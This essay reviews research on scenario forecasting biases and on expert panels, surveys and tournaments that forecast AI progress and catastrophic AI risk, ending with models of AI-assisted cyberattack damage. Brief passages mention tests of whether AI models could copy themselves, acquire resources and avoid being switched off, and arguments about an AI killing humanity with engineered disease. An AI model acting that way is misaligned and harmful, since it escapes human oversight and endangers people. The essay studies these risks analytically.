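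The forecasters chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. Tversky and Kahneman summarised the answers with the geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating (the geometric mean of 0.1 and 10 percent is 1 percent, and the ordinary average is about 5). The geometric mean was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

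These two figures cannot both be right. Every possible 1983 in which the Soviet Union invades Poland and relations break down is also one in which relations break down. In symbols, where the last term is the chance that there is an invasion if relations break down:

P(invasion and break) = P(break) × P(invasion given break)

The last term is at most 1, so the left side cannot be larger than P(break). The gap between the two groups' estimates understates the inconsistency, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If half of all breaks would have come with an invasion, a forecaster who put the probability of both at 0.47 percent should have put the probability of a break at 0.94 percent, nearly seven times the other group's figure.

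Judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone is now called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman used that name only for people who make this error when comparing the two directly. The forecasters in Istanbul made no such comparison, since each saw only one version.

The test doesn't show which figure was wrong. The mention of Poland may have made 0.47 percent too high, or the first group may have forgotten about Poland, in which case 0.14 percent was too low and the story improved the second group's estimate. Another item gives some support to the second explanation. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic price rise. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller here because anyone who thinks of a large fall in consumption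 will think of high prices anyway.

### Why a cause makes an event seem likelier

Adding a cause to the description of an event can make the event seem more likely, even though the description then excludes other possible causes. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling and asked students to rank how likely a police investigation was to reach various conclusions about him. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the conclusion was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 percent did, although this version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive raises the judged probability most when the motive is reasonable but not obvious, and good scenario writers look for such causes.

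Their explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations seems fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and that impression raises people's estimate of the probability that both events will happen, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

Merely imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. They could not have learned anything about the election from Carroll's instructions, so the difference was a distortion.

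Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. The students thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This is a problem for Quade's suggestion that a feared situation may be unlikely if nobody can construct a plausible path to it, because the failure may mean only that the path is hard to picture.

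### Ten likely steps

A scenario usually has many more steps than the one in Istanbul. Suppose a story has ten, and each is 90 percent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A reader who finds every step convincing may finish the story fairly sure of the ending, but at least one step will be wrong about two times in three. Each step would have to be more than 93 percent likely for the whole story to have an even chance of being right.

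Sceptics can misuse this calculation to make nearly any story look impossible by splitting it into many steps and ignoring the links between them, which cross-impact analysis was designed to capture. Suppose ten steps each have a 50 percent chance when considered separately. Multiplying these figures gives the whole story a chance of about 0.1 percent. But if each of the last nine steps is 95 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is almost a third.

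Stories also make people underestimate the chance of events that can happen in many different ways. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a plan's success makes a good scenario because it follows a sequence of likely steps, while its failure may come from any of many unlikely faults. If a new missile has 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 46 percent, even though no single failure would make a convincing story.

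### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The forecasters in Istanbul each read a one-clause scenario and gave one answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises that were closer to what scenario consultants do. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how political experts worked through possible futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy.

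The exercises became more and more specific. Experts considering the breakup of Canada imagined Quebec seceding, and then the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta explored ties with the United States. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the possibilities must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

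For example, an expert might start by giving Canada an 80 percent chance of staying together and a 20 percent chance of breaking up. She then considers four separate ways it could break up, finds each quite plausible, and gives each 15 percent, for a total of 60 percent. Nothing has made her less confident that Canada will stay together, so she leaves that at 80 percent, and her probabilities now add up to 140 percent.

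She could divide every figure by 1.4 to make them add up to 100, but the exercise would still have raised her estimate for break-up to 43 percent, more than twice the original. In a review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that Tetlock's two kinds of expert dealt with their errors differently. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, moved towards the probabilities they had given during it.

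The exercise also affected foxes most, especially those who specialised in the country concerned. Specialists know more that they can use to build a convincing story, and foxes are more willing to take such a story seriously. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, so the exercise did the most harm to the people an organiser would most want on a panel. Hedgehogs, whose overconfidence the consultants hoped to reduce, dismissed many of the stories and changed their estimates less.

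Participants raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the exercises seem to have made their forecasts less accurate. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their probabilities stopped adding up to 100 percent. A total of 158 percent is wrong whatever happens, but the evidence about accuracy comes from what happened in only two countries. One of those countries, Canada, stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had raised the probability of a break-up was not obviously foolish.

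### How much of the effect is wording?

In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, who was outspoken and bright and had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second.

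Critics reply that this may be a misunderstanding. In ordinary conversation, when someone offers a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist", the first seems to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the answer that separate groups of students, each shown only one of the descriptions in a list, still ranked the feminist bank teller higher. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, applies the same point to Istanbul, where the first group never saw the invasion and so had no reason to read the question as a break without one.

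Some forecasters in the second group may have misread the question in another way, as asking for the chance of a break if there were an invasion. But it is unlikely that most of them did, because 0.47 percent would be a very low estimate for that.

Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors short case histories and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by probability. On average, 91 percent ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Misreading cannot explain this result either, since 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. People also make this error when the word "probable" does not appear. In a game that offered some students a real $25, most bet on a sequence of die rolls even though they could have chosen a shorter sequence contained in it, which was therefore more probable.

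Still, wording makes a large difference. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second a higher figure. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25 percent did so, and the share was 11 percent among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

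I think the critics are right that people reason better than the Linda problem suggests. This should not reassure scenario writers much, though, because people reading a story are not normally asked to count.

### When a story helps

Whether an exercise like Tetlock's improves a forecast depends on how much the expert had neglected the outcome beforehand. Suppose an expert gives 95 percent to peace and 5 percent to war, then raises the estimate for war to 20 percent after reading a vivid scenario. Scaled back to a total of 100, the estimates are about 83 and 17 percent. The forecast is now much better if wars break out in 15 percent of such cases, but much worse if they break out in 5 percent. Most people are overconfident, so an exercise that gets them to consider other outcomes could help many of them, even though it made the forecasts of Tetlock's foxes worse.

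In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. The wider ranges are an improvement if the original ones were too narrow, as they usually are.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-term investments in transport. An expert who had worked through a scenario rated an investment more highly if it would be useful in that scenario, and less highly if it would not. If a board sees only one scenario, the choice of scenario can therefore tilt its decision. Working through several scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence, but afterwards they tended to prefer flexible investments. This preference is more encouraging, because a flexible investment makes sense for people who don't know which future they will get, even if their probability estimates are poor.

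Scenarios can also help people remember how uncertain they once were. After an event, people tend to think they had expected it all along. In a class published by Edge, Tetlock recommended countering this by imagining how things could have turned out differently. But LeCompte reports that when experts considered alternative histories, their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent, as they had with imagined futures.

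Later training tried to keep the benefits of scenarios and remove the errors. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, some participants learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the scenario course covered best and worst cases and the forces behind them, but also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Collins calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. This suggests that people can use scenarios and still forecast accurately, at least when someone checks that the probabilities add up correctly.

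### Paths and destinations

A story can be informative even if it is very unlikely to come true as written. The ten-step story has a 35 percent chance, but if its final event would also happen in 40 percent of the cases where the story goes wrong, the event's total probability is 61 percent (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4). Dismissing the ending because the path was improbable would be the opposite mistake to the one the forecasters in Istanbul made. If a path's probability is well founded, the event it leads to must be at least that probable. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this use of scenarios, along with stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

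The experiments are strongest as evidence against judging how likely a future is by how convincing its story seems. Detail and coherence make a story more convincing, but each added detail makes the exact story less probable. Leaving out numerical probabilities, as Kahn preferred, doesn't solve this, because readers form an impression of likelihood anyway. The same caution applies to a long narrative with dated events, such as AI 2027, although the experiments used much shorter texts and cannot show how large the effect would be at that length.

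Panels that rate several detailed scenarios are also at risk. Organisers can reduce the risk by asking panellists for the probability of the broad outcome before anyone reads a story. They can then ask panellists in how many of 100 possible futures each path occurs, and check that the probabilities of separate paths to the same outcome do not add up to more than the probability of that outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests that counting would prevent many errors, though they tested it on students rather than on forecasters with long scenarios.

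Much of what RAND and Shell did with scenarios requires no probability estimates. A war game can start from an unlikely crisis and still reveal that two allies have incompatible plans. An oil company can ask whether a refinery would survive a sudden price rise without knowing when one will come. Planners can also use scenarios to decide what to watch for. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance on questions five years ahead, but he still thought it worth looking for early signs that a scenario was coming about. Planners who do this also need to look for signs that the scenario is not coming about, because people who already find it convincing will notice the confirming signs first.

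## Expert panels on AI progress, from a 1973 Delphi to current tournaments

RAND's automation panel had considered thinking machines alongside refuse collection and office work. Nine years later, four AI researchers reported a Delphi study about AI. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) examined plausible applications of AI and their possible effects. Firschein and Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, and their two co-authors worked at SRI in Menlo Park. They presented the study at a conference that included three sessions on AI's funding, applications and impact. Funding was a worry that year because the mathematician James Lighthill had just told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers promised.

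A working product is easier to recognise than intelligence, so applications are a good subject for forecasts. But when a product arrives depends on demand as well as engineering. AI researchers can judge whether a machine could diagnose diseases, but they know less about whether hospitals would trust it or pay for it. TRW's engineers had the same difficulty when they rated the demand for their own inventions. The 1973 study attracted little attention afterwards, and in May 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's online library listed only one citation of it.

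### Surveys of AI researchers

Later researchers mostly collected AI forecasts through single-round surveys. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for an even chance was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains part of the change.

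The 2047 date is hard to take at face value because the same survey produced a median of 2116 when it asked about every occupation instead of every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But Grace's team told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. It seems more likely that "every occupation" sounds like a bigger change. If so, the wording moved the median by 69 years, compared with 13 for a year of unusually fast progress.

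A Delphi organiser could have shown respondents the two medians and asked them to resolve the contradiction. Respondents to a single-round survey cannot revise their answers or see one another's reasons. But they answer independently, so feedback has not narrowed the spread of their answers.

Errors that the respondents share are probably a bigger weakness than the missing rounds, since a second round reduced the error of Dalkey's groups by only 4 or 5 percent. Grace's team acknowledged that AI researchers have no known talent for forecasting. Sarma and colleagues also mention limited data suggesting that older predictions tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. In 2023 the median of 2047 was 24 years ahead.

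### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, came closer to Delphi with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or catastrophic risks in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two.

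Karger explained the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the institute combined teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone revised again. Finally, each combined team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make last changes.

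The first stage works like the first round of a Delphi study, and the last resembles controlled feedback. In between, participants argued directly with one another, which Delphi's inventors had wanted to prevent. Participants still had some anonymity, because they mostly knew their teammates only by username. They wrote more than five million words.

The institute also took much more care over wording than RAND had in 1964. It spent about six months on definitions, some of them three pages long. It defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

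#### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

An organiser can pay people for accurate forecasts about 2024, but participants will not wait until 2100 to be paid, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how close those predictions were. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

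Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but expects the experts to say 3 percent and the superforecasters 0.4 percent. Her score depends only on her predictions of the two groups' answers. The method assumes that she will predict them best by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. That is reasonable when everyone has similar information, but a correct argument that nobody else has noticed does not improve a participant's score.

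Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores thought the risks were lower. The five AI experts who scored in the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median for all 30 who answered was 12 percent. Nobody knows whether reciprocal scores predict accuracy over many decades. If they do, this is a good reason to prefer the lower figure. The superforecasters were also no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Their advantage in these scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have discussed forecasts together for years.

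### Twelve percent or two

These were the median forecasts at the end of the tournament:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts gave catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times. In the interview, Karger said the experts put extinction from AI at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent, but those were the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause.

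The teams' written arguments were mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could kill nearly everyone if it did. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find them. Others replied that there were many possible methods, including engineered diseases, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

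Both groups were unusual samples. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. About half of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. The 12 percent figure therefore reflects the views of 30 AI specialists who were willing to spend months writing about global catastrophes, and the field as a whole may think differently.

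The smallest figures in the table deserve particular caution. A median of 0.0001 percent, for example, may mean little more than "hardly possible". In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from AI either as a percentage or as odds, with examples of rare events shown beside the odds. Answers in the two formats differed by a factor of nearly a million. The wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but the institute had not tested this.

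The disagreement mattered less than expected for some decisions. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but apparently thought additional money would do more good in AI. Others have used the forecasts in their analyses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the danger of biological catastrophes, while warning that the forecasts may be wrong.

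### Why four months of argument changed so little

The institute had expected the groups to converge, but they hardly did, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

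This is plausible, but the tournament also had practical problems. One participant recalled that people were tired by the time the two groups met, and that discussion was optional at that stage. Others said that written comments were a poor way to explore complicated disagreements, and that replies sometimes took more than a week.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI alone is unlikely to resolve.

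Participants in the tournament did not converge, whereas RAND's students had moved quickly towards the median on questions about telephones in Africa. The students had little invested in their answers and knew they were guessing. The tournament's participants often had firm views and reasons for them. As with Bell Canada's two panels, the disagreement was probably more useful to planners than a single median would have been.

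#### Looking for a question that would settle it

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Karger said that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood one another's arguments by the end, so fatigue and misunderstanding cannot fully explain the disagreement.

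They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. The best one they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. But they gave a yes only about a 1 percent chance. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is the sceptics' estimate after a no:

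0.1 = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × *x*

This gives *x* ≈ 0.09, so the answer they expected would leave their estimate almost unchanged.

Despite the gap between their headline figures, both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance to a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their dispute was about how soon a disaster might follow the arrival of powerful AI.

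### Checking the near-term forecasts

The tournament also included many questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 whose answers have come in. Progress in AI was much faster than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened:

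| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the four results were independent. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is stronger than that from any single question but much weaker than 65 to 1.

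It may also show optimism about new technology more than superior knowledge. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

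Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as it had for Dalkey's students, but the median did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

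That is a poor result for four months of work, at least for near-term accuracy. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on those questions, though it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. A user who does not know in advance which kind of question she has still has some reason to consult people.

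### A panel that answers again and again

In 2025 the institute began a three-year project to follow the same kinds of people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry and policy research. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Sarma and colleagues report that in the early surveys the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

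Some of the panel's questions have answers that are easy to look up, such as a benchmark score, but others are harder to resolve. The institute described three possible worlds in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Since 2030 will probably match none of the descriptions exactly, the institute asked panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The experts' average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute initially presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

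These are different quantities. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23 percent, although the first sees no chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out the mistake and the institute revised its report and the summary. Several rounds of questioning would not have caught this error, because the organisers made it when they interpreted the answers.

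In February 2026 the institute published a survey forecasting when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability. Its summary called the superforecasters bullish about this. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected that the full report was much more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but Bell Canada's planners had found a similar problem when colleagues remembered a panel's headline and ignored the qualifications.

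The survey topics have moved closer to the concerns of the 2022 tournament. The fourth survey, which the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covered how AI might speed up its own development, and the value and hiring of technology companies. In the eighth, published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete would change. They also repeated a forecast from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

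This was the first repeated question, and repetition is the panel's main advantage over earlier studies. When the median in the surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047, some of the change could have come from different people answering. RAND's 1964 panels had the same problem. The institute can see whether individuals changed their minds by comparing only the answers of people who responded both times.

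The ninth survey, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again covered catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, the threshold used in 2022. It also covered smaller disasters, losses from cybercrime and the first time a major government restricts the release of an AI model. The questions about cybercrime and government restrictions are more useful for testing the panel because their answers could be clear within a few years.

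### How forecasters did on 2025

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, helped address this by asking people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

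Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were people enthusiastic or worried about AI rather than a cross-section of the field. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in Grace's survey did. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

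| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
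| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, even though both scores changed a lot that year. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to about 25 percent. People who answered before the announcement were generally too pessimistic, and those who answered afterwards were somewhat too optimistic, so their errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

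Respondents underestimated how quickly AI would advance in cybersecurity. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Revenue also grew much faster than respondents expected, even those who thought AI might soon transform the world. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But applying the forecast's implied growth of 3.4 times to that figure gives only about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated only progress on software problems and the level of public concern, though their forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual figure.

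Another group of questions asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, so the outcomes depended partly on what the company decided to measure and admit. Respondents gave a 65 percent chance that its rating for autonomy would rise from low to medium, and 60 percent for cybersecurity, and both rose. They gave only a 30 percent chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category in April.

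Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the seven measures in the table, about 77 percent of these ranges contained it, varying from 58 percent for revenue to 87 percent for software problems. This suggests excellent calibration, much better than that of the overconfident students in Brown's 1970 experiment, but the evidence is limited. Everyone faced the same seven outcomes, so the hundreds of ranges amount to only seven tests. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

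### Does near-term accuracy tell us whom to trust about 2100?

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The institute also found no consistent pattern when it divided participants into quarters by accuracy. It therefore cannot use accuracy on questions about 2024 to choose among estimates of the risk of extinction. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the AI benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

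Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved so far, so its result could change as more do. Morris, writing with the institute, also explains that people who were worried about AI and people who were not gave similar forecasts on many short-term questions. The outcomes of those questions therefore cannot show which group is right about 2100.

A near-term result can still be useful evidence about AI, even if it is little help in judging who forecasts better. In a further survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and said it would be 1 percent if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Olympiad medals and benchmark scores are evidence about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, so they should affect the overall estimate of extinction risk.

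Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20 percent chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, and puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent if it arrives by then and 0.03 percent if it does not. Her total is:

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.03% ≈ 0.22%

If faster progress then persuades her that artificial general intelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2070, her estimate of the risk of extinction rises to about 0.61 percent, almost three times the original figure. But the experts in the same survey put the risk at 2 percent overall, and at 6 percent if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Even if she became certain that it would, her estimate would reach only 1 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics score provides very little evidence about either.

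The next large set of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. A yes would count heavily against the superforecasters' timelines, but how such systems behave once people depend on them would be a better test of the experts' fears.

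## Using Delphi to put numbers on AI risks

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the probability of a catastrophe as a single number. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, instead splits a harm into steps and asks experts about each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

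### Splitting an attack into steps

Each of the nine models estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first filled in the figures for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. One of their models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They assumed 10 groups making 200 attempts a year each, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

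10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4 percent is the product of separate estimates for each stage of an attack, since every stage has to succeed. The researchers also checked the result against outside data. Their figures imply that each ten-person group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much per head, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. The 1951 bombing panel had no such check, though this one also relies on a guess, the figure of 3,000 people.

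Experts then estimate how AI would change each factor. If AI raised the number of groups by 20 percent and the attempts per group by 50 percent, and doubled the chance of success, the damage would be 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.6 times as high. This ratio would stay the same even if the original estimate of the number of groups were off by a factor of ten, so the comparisons are more reliable than the dollar figures.

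### From test scores to crimes

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to describe how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws. The experts looked at one task at a time, imagined an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones, and estimated the factors for attackers who had that AI.

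Some of the model's inputs are only loosely related to the benchmarks. The model includes the probability that a victim pays the ransom, but neither benchmark tests negotiation. The researchers linked this probability to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the criminals could encrypt the data. Many of the experts found it hard to draw any conclusion about ransom payments from such puzzles.

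Real AI systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as one that could solve the 14 easiest. It had solved only two of them. The estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a system with a different mix of abilities from the real one. They also went out of date quickly. The study put the best Cybench score at about 55 percent, and by the end of 2025 the best score had reached 82 percent.

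### How the IDEA protocol differs from Delphi

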